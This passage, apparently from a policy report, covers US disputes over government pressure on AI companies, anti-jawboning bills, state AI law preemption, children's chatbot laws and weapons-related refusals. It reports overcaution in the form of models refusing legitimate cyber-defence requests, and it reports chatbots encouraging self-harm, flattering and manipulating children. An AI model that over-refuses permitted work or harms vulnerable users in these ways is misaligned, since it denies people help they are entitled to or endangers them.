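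Hickok helped bring that complaint, so she is not a neutral judge of it. Agencies also had a partial excuse for using Grok. xAI had signed an 18-month contract at 42 cents per agency in September 2025, before OMB issued its memo, and OMB did not require agencies to reopen every existing contract. But this better justifies keeping Grok than expanding its use. Hickok also criticizes OMB more broadly for letting vendors test their own products without requiring an independent check. The order is therefore weaker than its title suggests, and it may do little to constrain a company on good terms with the administration.

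Republicans have a consistency problem too. In December 2024, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff opposed making federal funding depend on a company's policies for its models' outputs. Seven months later, Trump imposed a very similar condition on federal purchases. Contracts differ from grants, because an agency has a better reason to care about the quality of a tool it will use than about the opinions of a company it subsidises. Still, the staff had objected to the leverage that money gives officials, and the government also has a lot of leverage as a large customer.

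If Biden had ordered agencies to buy only models that avoided "misinformation" about vaccines, Republicans would probably have called it censorship. Trump's order has no expiry date, and its reasoning about the government as a buyer applies whichever ideas a president dislikes. A Democratic successor could keep the order, replace its reference to DEI with one to vaccine misinformation, and defend it on the same grounds.

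## Bills against government pressure and the fight over state AI laws

On 20 March 2026, while agencies were adding political neutrality requirements to their AI contracts, the White House asked Congress to stop officials from coercing AI companies over their models' answers. In the same document, it asked Congress to override many state AI laws. Republicans have defended both proposals as protection against censorship, although many of the state laws have little to do with speech.

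### The White House framework and two bills

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommends that Congress prevent the government from coercing technology companies "to ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". It also recommends that Congress give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on an AI platform or "dictate the information" the platform provides.

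The first recommendation covers only coercion for partisan or ideological ends, so it would not affect an official who pressed a company to block instructions for a weapon. The second has no such limit, so someone could accuse the same official of dictating information. The White House evidently did not want to end contact with developers, because it also asked Congress to make sure national security agencies can understand the most advanced models, partly by consulting the companies.

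Members of Congress announced two bills on 11 June. Harriet Hageman, the Wyoming Republican who had sat on the Select Subcommittee, introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act. Her announcement, Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), cites the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies as the reason for it. Under the bill, as her office summarises it, a citizen could sue a federal employee who acts to "coerce, compel, direct, induce, or encourage" an AI provider to do any of four things:

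- suppress, remove or alter outputs because of viewpoint, ideology or religious belief
- change training data, model weights or settings to filter or distort expression because of viewpoint
- deny a user access, or give a worse service, because of the user's viewpoint or party
- collect or disclose a user's prompts in order to monitor or penalise lawful expression.

A court would apply the bill's text, which may differ from this summary. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, had no text on file in mid-June. Hageman's office says the bill extends her earlier proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *First Amendment Accountability Act* (2025), which would let people sue anyone in the executive branch except the president and vice-president. If the new bill covers the same officials, a citizen could probably sue a White House aide such as Rob Flaherty, but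 not the president who employed him.

Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote the other bill, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which covers broadcasters and social media as well as AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026), Cruz justified it by pointing to the Biden administration's dealings with technology companies and Wyden by pointing to threats against late-night television shows. The two bills differ in several ways:

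| | Preventing AI Censorship Act | JAWBONE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Anything from coercion to encouragement | Coercion or attempted coercion |
| Must the official target a viewpoint? | Yes, for changes to outputs, training or access | No |
| Who may sue | Injured US citizens | Injured people and companies, and state attorneys general for their residents |
| Public log of officials' messages | No | Yes |
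| Exception for AI that the government itself uses | None in the office's summary | Yes |

Neither bill applies to state officials, so Missouri's attorney general could still threaten OpenAI over ChatGPT's ranking of Trump. The company would have to rely on the First Amendment alone.

Hageman's bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day she introduced it, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) showed no further action ten days later. She was its only sponsor. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supports the bill, has urged her to find cosponsors from both parties and add a public log like the one in the JAWBONE Act.

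The JAWBONE Act has advanced further. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee approved it by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first.

### A health agency and answers about vaccines

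Suppose a CDC scientist emails OpenAI to say that ChatGPT overstates the risk of a vaccine's side effect, and asks the company to correct the answer. Making no threat doesn't protect her under Hageman's bill, because she has encouraged a company to alter an output. The Fifth Circuit's test required officials to have "significantly encouraged" a decision, but the summary of Hageman's bill omits "significantly".

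The scientist's liability would therefore depend on what counts as a "viewpoint". She should be safe if she sends a corrected figure, because she is disputing a fact, but the bill would apply if she asks the company to stop ChatGPT from presenting arguments against vaccination, because she is trying to suppress an opinion. Many requests would fall between the two. For example, the statement that a vaccine is not safe enough for healthy children combines data with a judgement about acceptable risk, and a critic of the vaccine could argue that the CDC's own figure expresses the government's viewpoint. A cautious official might not write at all, and the company would lose her advice.

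The JAWBONE Act deals with this email more sensibly. It defines coercion as taking a harmful or unfavourable action, threatening one, or implying that one is possible. A judge would consider the official's tone, her power over the company, whether she wrote in private, whether she offered useful facts, and whether she said her message had no legal force. A polite correction from the CDC would probably not count as coercion. But the agency would have to record the email in a public database, so critics could challenge the CDC's figure while the company was still using it.

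If a White House aide asked OpenAI to remove arguments against vaccination and mentioned antitrust enforcement in the same message, both bills would very likely apply.

A user would still have to show an injury. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, Justice Barrett rejected the argument that people could sue because officials had restricted other people's posts they wanted to read, calling it "startlingly broad." A ChatGPT user is in a somewhat better position because he received the altered answer himself, but he would have trouble proving that one email caused the change.

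The JAWBONE Act would help by letting people sue over failed attempts at coercion. It would also let a judge give plaintiffs 30 days, and sometimes 60, to gather evidence before deciding whether to dismiss the case. But Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement that plaintiffs show an injury, so the AI company would often be the most credible plaintiff. Hageman's office says the right to sue belongs to "any American citizen", which leaves it unclear whether a company could sue under her bill.

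### A testing body and requests about pathogens

If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, found that a model gave useful help with making a virus more infectious, it might ask the developer to train the model to refuse. That request would encourage the developer to suppress an output, but Hageman's bill should not cover it, because a laboratory method is not a political or religious opinion.

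The bill would probably allow much broader requests too, because First Amendment law distinguishes between restricting a subject and restricting one opinion about it. If an official asked a company to make its model refuse every question about the origin of COVID-19, the refusals would apply equally to people who believed in a laboratory leak and those who did not. The official could argue that this was not viewpoint discrimination, even though it would keep users from the same debate that Facebook's ban restricted. A judge might reject that argument if the official's real aim was to protect one theory. Still, limiting the bill to viewpoint discrimination leaves this gap, although it also protects legitimate safety requests.

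The JAWBONE Act has no viewpoint test, which led to the main argument about AI in the Senate committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. The bill makes an exception for officials enforcing federal law, but Cantwell said no federal AI law covers such a request, so the employee might be sued. Cruz disagreed, though he promised to work with her on the AI provisions. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject her amendment, which would have removed the bill's references to AI providers.

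Cantwell's employee only "asks", and a request without a threat is not coercion under the bill. The bill also protects only "information", which it defines as lawful expression protected by the First Amendment. Officials would still have reason to worry, because scientific writing about dangerous subjects is often lawful and the bill gives no immunity to an official who wrongly believed that the speech was unprotected. A request from an agency with power over the company could also look like an implied threat. The testing centre cannot block a release, so its requests carry less of this risk than those of a regulator that can.

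Congress could largely solve Cantwell's problem by passing a law on dangerous capabilities, because officials who enforced it within the limits of the First Amendment would fall under the exception. A safety law and a law against jawboning would then work together, contrary to the suspicion in *Censorship's Next Frontier* that regulation mainly gives officials leverage.

The government's formal powers may matter more than its requests. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked both models for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that officials gave no public explanation. Hageman's bill would not obviously apply, since the controls did not target a viewpoint, and the government could invoke the JAWBONE Act's exception for enforcing federal law.

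### A purchasing office and neutral answers

Hageman's bill is hardest to reconcile with her own party's policy. If a purchasing officer following Trump's neutrality rules told a vendor to remove answers that favour DEI or lose its contract, the officer would be directing the vendor to alter outputs, using money to induce the change, and naming an ideology. The bill appears to cover that conduct, judging by the wording in its summary. A demand to present both sides of a question is less clearly covered because it adds a viewpoint instead of removing one, but the vendor would still be altering answers because of the opinions in them.

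The summary has no exception for AI that the government buys for itself. Hageman's office cites Trump's order on "woke AI" as support for the bill, but an official who carried out that order might be sued under the bill. A court could avoid this result by treating the official's demand as the government's choice about its own tools. The bill's full text may contain an exception, but if it doesn't, Hageman should add one.

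Cruz and Wyden's bill exempts directions that relate directly to an agency's official use of an AI system, so the purchasing officer could ask for neutral answers from the government's version of a model. The exemption would not protect her if she threatened the contract to get the public version changed. The Supreme Court has made a similar distinction for federal funding.

Few people could sue over the government's version. Hageman's earlier bill bars federal employees from suing their employer over conduct within the employment relationship, which could exclude many of the tool's users. The best plaintiff would be a member of the public who could prove that a contract had changed the public model.

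### State laws and "truthful outputs"

Republicans wanted to override state AI laws before they used the censorship argument much. On 18 September 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on whether the country should have one national AI policy (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2026). The subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, said that all fifty states had some form of AI regulation and that about a thousand pieces of legislation would create a "patchwork". He feared that conflicting rules would slow American companies while China copied their work. He did not mention censorship or COVID-19 in his opening statement.

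Parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots were in the room when Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered. If Congress preempts state "requirements", he said, courts will read that to include the common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue over negligence and defective products. A federal law could then leave injured customers with no claim, even in a state that had never passed an AI law.

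President Trump brought truth and ideology into the dispute on 11 December 2025 with an executive order telling the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The instruction appears under a heading about state laws "mandating deceptive conduct", according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) notes.

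Colorado had banned "algorithmic discrimination", which *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes as AI output that might lead to decisions disfavouring people. Trump's order treats such a ban as a state forcing companies to falsify information. For example, a lender's model might accurately predict which applicants will repay a loan but approve a smaller share of one racial group than of another. If the state penalises the uneven result, the lender may change the scores to even it out, which would make some of them less accurate.

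This resembles the complaint about Facebook's demotion of "often-true content" on vaccines. In both cases, critics object that government wants true information changed or hidden because it dislikes the effects. But a loan score is a prediction that a company uses to make a decision about someone, not an opinion, and nobody has stopped the borrower or the lender from saying anything.

### The FTC and Colorado

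The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline. Both commissioners voted to seek comments. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into changing outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives, but did not mention the pandemic.

The FTC bases its argument on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Customers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for accuracy, so a company that secretly steers the system's answers towards another goal misleads them. Complying with a state law does not excuse this deception, according to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Since a state cannot make a company break federal law, the FTC concludes that federal law overrides Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

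The FTC weakens this conclusion by conceding that a company may avoid deception by truthfully telling customers what its model aims to do. A lender or its software supplier could therefore obey both governments by following Colorado's law and disclosing that it had done so. The two laws would conflict only if the state also forbade the disclosure. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group usually sceptical of regulation, told the FTC that the established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act". *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, which Tech Policy Press ran before the FTC published its position, argued that the agency lacked the power to do much of what Trump wanted. A policy statement would only tell companies how the FTC reads the law, and a court would have to decide whether Colorado's rules survive.

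The proposal would affect private developers more than its origin suggests. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson invited the public to report "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", which could include a developer's own choices in a state with no AI law. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* calls this a "fairly aggressive theory" of regulation from an administration that says it wants less. It also resembles the consumer fraud theory in Andrew Bailey's letters about Trump's ranking. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) raise the same objection Republicans made to Biden's health officials, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

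Safety refusals are mostly outside the dispute. The law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC sees no problem with blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, and that honest mistakes are not deceptive in themselves. A company whose model refuses to help with malware would therefore face little risk from the FTC.

By July, Colorado had repealed and replaced its original rules, but the FTC's proposal still gives the "recently revised" Act as an example. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* says the FTC objected to liability for statistically uneven results across protected groups. The FTC took comments until 31 July.

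### The case for the state laws

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal. Most state AI laws regulate what companies do with AI and what they disclose about it, not which opinions a model expresses, which gives defenders of these laws a good general answer to the censorship argument.

The answer works best for discrimination in decisions. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of a model's score, the state may judge that rejection without considering what a chatbot says about race. Federal employment law has long restricted hiring tests that produce unequal results the employer cannot justify. The loan example shows that such a rule can reduce accuracy somewhat, which is a fair objection, but it would also apply to a lender who used a spreadsheet. A badly drafted law could still reach speech, for instance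 if it made a developer liable whenever a chatbot's general answers reflected unfavourably on a group. Legislators can prevent that by limiting the law to decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters.

Laws that require AI developers to publish their safety policies do not necessarily change how AI models answer, because developers can still write the policies they like. But required disclosure could become a means of pressuring them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, finding that it probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. Requiring developers to report tests for dangerous capabilities raises that problem much less.

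Rules on catastrophic risk have even less to do with political opinion. A state can require a plan to keep a model from helping with a biological attack without requiring the model's answers about vaccines to match the state's views.

The censorship argument is a poor justification for the White House's proposed framework. The framework would preempt state laws on AI development and stop states from penalising developers when someone else misuses a model. It would preserve generally applicable state laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection. It would therefore leave intact the power Bailey used to threaten four companies, while removing safety rules that have nothing to do with politics. The White House mainly argues that preemption would help national competitiveness and avoid the burden of fifty different sets of rules, which is a stronger case than the censorship argument.

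### Senator Blackburn's draft

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, combined the censorship complaint with a call for a much larger federal role. Her Senate discussion draft, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, has the stated aims of promoting innovation, protecting children, creators and communities, and acting to "stop censorship". In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn promises that it would replace the patchwork of state laws with a single set of rules and make AI platforms promote "viewpoint diversity".

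Blackburn's proposal would require developers of high-risk AI systems to hire independent auditors each year to look for discrimination by viewpoint or political affiliation, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. She said the audits would address a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures".

Independent audits could find bias against either party, but they would also give developers a legal reason to worry about each political answer. A bad audit would put pressure on a company to change its model's political answers, and Hageman wants to let citizens sue officials who demand such changes. The two Republicans share the same complaint about censorship but hold nearly opposite views of what government should do about it.

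### Preemption in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment, led by Blackburn, that removed a moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. Democrats went further in March 2026 with a bill to prohibit federal preemption of state AI laws. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) quotes the bill's Senate sponsor, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, defending the states' "common-sense regulation" against Trump. Schatz also voted for the JAWBONE Act in committee, so at least one senator wants both to restrain federal pressure on AI companies and to keep state AI laws.

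The main bipartisan proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "disastrous". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

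In July, members of both parties introduced part of the draft as a separate bill. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By September, House and Senate members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

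Opponents are also fighting preemption outside Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that only Congress, not a president or an agency, could displace those laws. The Democrats' gains in November's elections make it harder to pass preemption on the White House's terms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

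Such a compromise would probably have to resemble the Obernolte–Trahan draft, with fewer state rules in exchange for binding federal rules on the most dangerous risks. Republicans who want preemption would then have to accept federal officials with real power over AI developers. Cruz's staff and the House Judiciary Committee's staff had warned against such power, citing the censorship of social media.

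## Refusals that legislators want: children, weapons and cyberattacks

On 30 April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would make companies criminally liable for some of their chatbots' answers to children. The committee's members include Ted Cruz, whose staff had warned that AI regulators might turn to censorship, and Eric Schmitt, who, as Missouri's attorney general, had sued the Biden administration over the moderation of pandemic posts. Politicians who object when chatbots refuse to discuss politics often want them to refuse more requests from children or about weapons.

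### What chatbots may tell children

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the bill, known as the GUARD Act. According to Blumenthal's office, it would make it a crime for a company to knowingly or recklessly offer minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct or that solicits, induces or coerces them into suicide, self-injury or violence. The bill would also ban "AI companions" for anyone under 18. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a press release from Hawley's office.

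The bill has support well beyond the political centre. Conservatives such as Tom Cotton and Mike Lee became cosponsors in December 2025, as Hawley's office announced in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). The law firm Covington counted seventeen cosponsors in May 2026, when the bill was waiting for a vote in the full Senate.

States have moved faster than Congress:

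| Measure | Main requirement | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | A plan to keep self-harm content from all users, and limits on sexual content for known minors | Senate 33–3, Assembly 59–1 | Signed 13 October 2025 |
| SB 1119, California | Reasonable measures against a longer list of harmful outputs to children | Senate 39–0, Assembly 64–4 | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| S 9051, New York | No companion chatbots for under-18s | Unanimous | Passed by legislators in June 2026 |
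| GUARD Act, Congress | No AI companions for under-18s, and criminal penalties for some outputs | Unanimous in committee | Awaiting a full Senate vote in May 2026 |

Seven Democrats, led by state senator Steve Padilla, sponsored SB 243, and LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records only four votes against its final passage across the two chambers. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, so the law requires redirection as well as refusal. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

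The self-harm rule also covers adults, and the law does not define "self-harm content". A cautious company could comply by over-refusing, for example by blocking a novelist's scene or a student's essay on assisted dying. The threat of lawsuits makes this more likely.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at about the same time. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging suicide. Newsom said it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) said that Newsom had largely sided with technology groups that lobbied hard on both bills. But ArcaMax reported that the trade group TechNet had opposed SB 243, and that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, had withdrawn its support for that bill because of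 exemptions for industry.

California's legislators returned in 2026 with SB 1119, which they called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a release from the bill's authors, says companies must take reasonable measures to prevent self-harm content, sexually explicit material, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family. Companies must also assess risks before release and submit to independent audits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

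The COVID-19 comparison is weak here for two reasons. Facebook's ban on claims that the virus was man-made looked foolish once the evidence shifted, but no new evidence could justify a chatbot encouraging a 14-year-old to kill himself. Legislators also passed the laws in public votes, and companies can challenge them in court, whereas the White House's emails to Facebook stayed private for years.

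In April 2021 YouTube removed a recording of Florida governor Ron DeSantis's discussion with a panel of scientists. By spring 2026 he was promoting AI rules that, according to an opinion article from RealClearWire (2026), would effectively require adults as well as minors to identify themselves before using a chatbot. He can consistently believe that platforms should not suppress a scientific debate and that chatbots should not flirt with children, but requiring adults to show identification before asking a chatbot about lockdowns is harder to defend.

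### Free-speech objections to the children's bills

Civil-liberties groups and libertarians have been more consistent than the politicians. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called the GUARD Act a "sprawling surveillance and censorship regime" in a text that Techdirt republished as *A Surveillance Mandate Disguised As Child Safety*. EFF's main concern is age checks, which it argues would force companies to collect sensitive identity data and, as a result, make people speak less freely. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, quoted by the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown, says the checks would burden "every adult, not just minors".

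The ban on companions may be the bill's weakest part. The R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* quotes the bill's description of a companion as a chatbot that "provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". Those words fit almost any modern chatbot. If a court read them that broadly, a 17-year-old could not ask ChatGPT about the lab leak or algebra. R Street also supports Harriet Hageman's bill against government pressure on AI companies, so it applies the same principle in both cases.

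FIRE, which had told Congress about ChatGPT's refusals in 2024, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot answers through the rights of the model's developer and the user who wrote the prompt. A column in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, warned of "putting Congress' thumb on the scale of what is acceptable speech". NetChoice, a technology trade group, relied on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. These censorship arguments draw on older disputes over games, pornography and age checks, and do not depend on the pandemic.

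Legislators' reply to the First Amendment objection could also weaken protection for chatbots' political answers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) adopts the view of the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein that the First Amendment lets government stop an AI system that acts without human direction. It cites a Florida judge who let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed despite the company's free-speech defence, though the case later settled. If chatbot answers had so little protection, Missouri's attorney general would find it easier to punish OpenAI for ChatGPT's ranking of Trump. Sunstein does accept that restrictions on AI might violate the rights of human beings, such as the people who read its answers.

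The committee's staff also make the narrower and better argument that the bill mostly covers things an adult would probably be criminally or civilly liable for saying to a child. That is a good defence of a rule against encouraging suicide, but it does little to justify the rule against flattery, since adults may legally flatter children.

Other opponents relied little on the First Amendment. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that called SB 1119 too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said it would cost startups too much. *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, combines a speech objection with the argument that compliance costs would shield large companies from smaller rivals. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*,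 counts nearly 100 state bills and fears a patchwork of state laws. She does compare chatbots with social media, but her complaint is that legislators are copying age checks and content restrictions that failed there.

Large companies have often preferred to shape the rules. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to word state safety laws so that some of their key products are exempt. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media had their own California ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after advocacy groups objected to its terms and the way it was proposed. Legislators built on its framework in SB 1119.

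Members of Congress disagree largely about how strict online child-safety rules should be. The House overwhelmingly passed a package of such rules in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some of them covering chatbots, and that several senators called the House version "toothless".

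Senators from both parties kept introducing bills over the summer. In June, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a federal framework for chatbots and children (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). EFF objected that another Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, would impose a single set of parental controls on every family (Mullin's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026)).

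### Help with biology and cyberattacks

Developers use training and filters to limit the help their models give with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask the same question, some developers also set different limits for different customers.

Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research, such as hospital laboratories, can apply for Mythos if they need help that Fable won't give.

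Facebook could not sensibly have done the same in 2021. It banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made on the grounds that it was false, and a virologist posting the claim would not have made it true. The danger of a laboratory method, however, may depend on which customer has it.

Vetting still excludes some students and independent researchers, who may have no organisation to apply through, and it lets the AI company decide whose purpose is legitimate. Some of the people who investigated the laboratory theory in 2020 and 2021 were amateurs. To judge whether scientists could have engineered the virus, they had to learn how laboratories alter coronaviruses, and questions about that might trigger a biology filter. A filter could therefore hinder the same debate that Facebook restricted, even though nobody at the AI company had ruled the theory false. This is the best argument for applying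 the COVID-19 comparison to biology refusals, but it supports narrower filters and easier vetting, not unrestricted help.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured a similar problem using 2,390 examples from a student cyber-defence competition. Models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive words 2.7 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system against attack. Models also refused more often when users said they had permission.

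Average refusal rates can hide this burden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the filters Anthropic tested against chemical, biological and similar weapons increased refusals in its ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But most users never ask about pathogens, so a microbiologist could still have requests refused often.

The benefit of the limits is also hard to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. It also did not test what a trained biologist could do with them.

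These are complaints about lost work and unnecessary caution, and politicians have largely not taken them up. No prominent politician appears to have called it censorship when a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen or write malware. Marc Andreessen's claim that AI safety and AI censorship are "the same thing" would logically cover biology refusals, though, and House Republicans included even weapons testing in their account of censorship. Calling these refusals censorship would win few votes, since about 70% of voters in the Institute for Family Studies' survey wanted major penalties for a company whose AI instructs a terrorist.

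### The cryptography findings

A dispute in early December 2026 more closely resembled the pandemic emails. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. It also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

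OpenAI and Anthropic issued their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) on 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

As in 2021, officials had privately asked technology companies to hold back information. This time the information was dangerous because it was correct, since a method of breaking a code that didn't work would harm nobody. An NSA request could still be unreasonable, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the agency asked for too much.

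The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected on practical grounds in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Critics who want to raise free speech have a better precedent than Facebook in *Junger v. Daley*, a dispute over export rules for encryption software. In that case, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

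### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

The Commerce Department did use the word "censorship" about AI safety work. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

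Lutnick gave no example of the institute censoring anything. His accusation closely matched the House Republicans' argument of six months earlier.

The renamed centre kept most of the institute's work, and FedScoop judged its primary role to be "more or less the same". Lutnick's department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department may have chosen the word "demonstrable" to keep testers away from vaguer harms such as misinformation. It also asked the centre to look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

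The censorship charge therefore led to a new name for the institute and probably a narrower focus, but the administration did not treat weapons testing as censorship once it was in charge of it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the administration fought Anthropic over limits on the government's own use of AI. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused in February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit.

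Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of trying to dictate how the military fights. He borrowed the word "woke" from the argument about biased chatbots, but his complaint was about control. Anthropic was refusing to let a customer use its product in two particular ways, not hiding an opinion or a disputed fact.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case that elected officials and the courts, not a contractor, should decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It could act on that principle by buying from another company. The supply-chain label went much further by threatening Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

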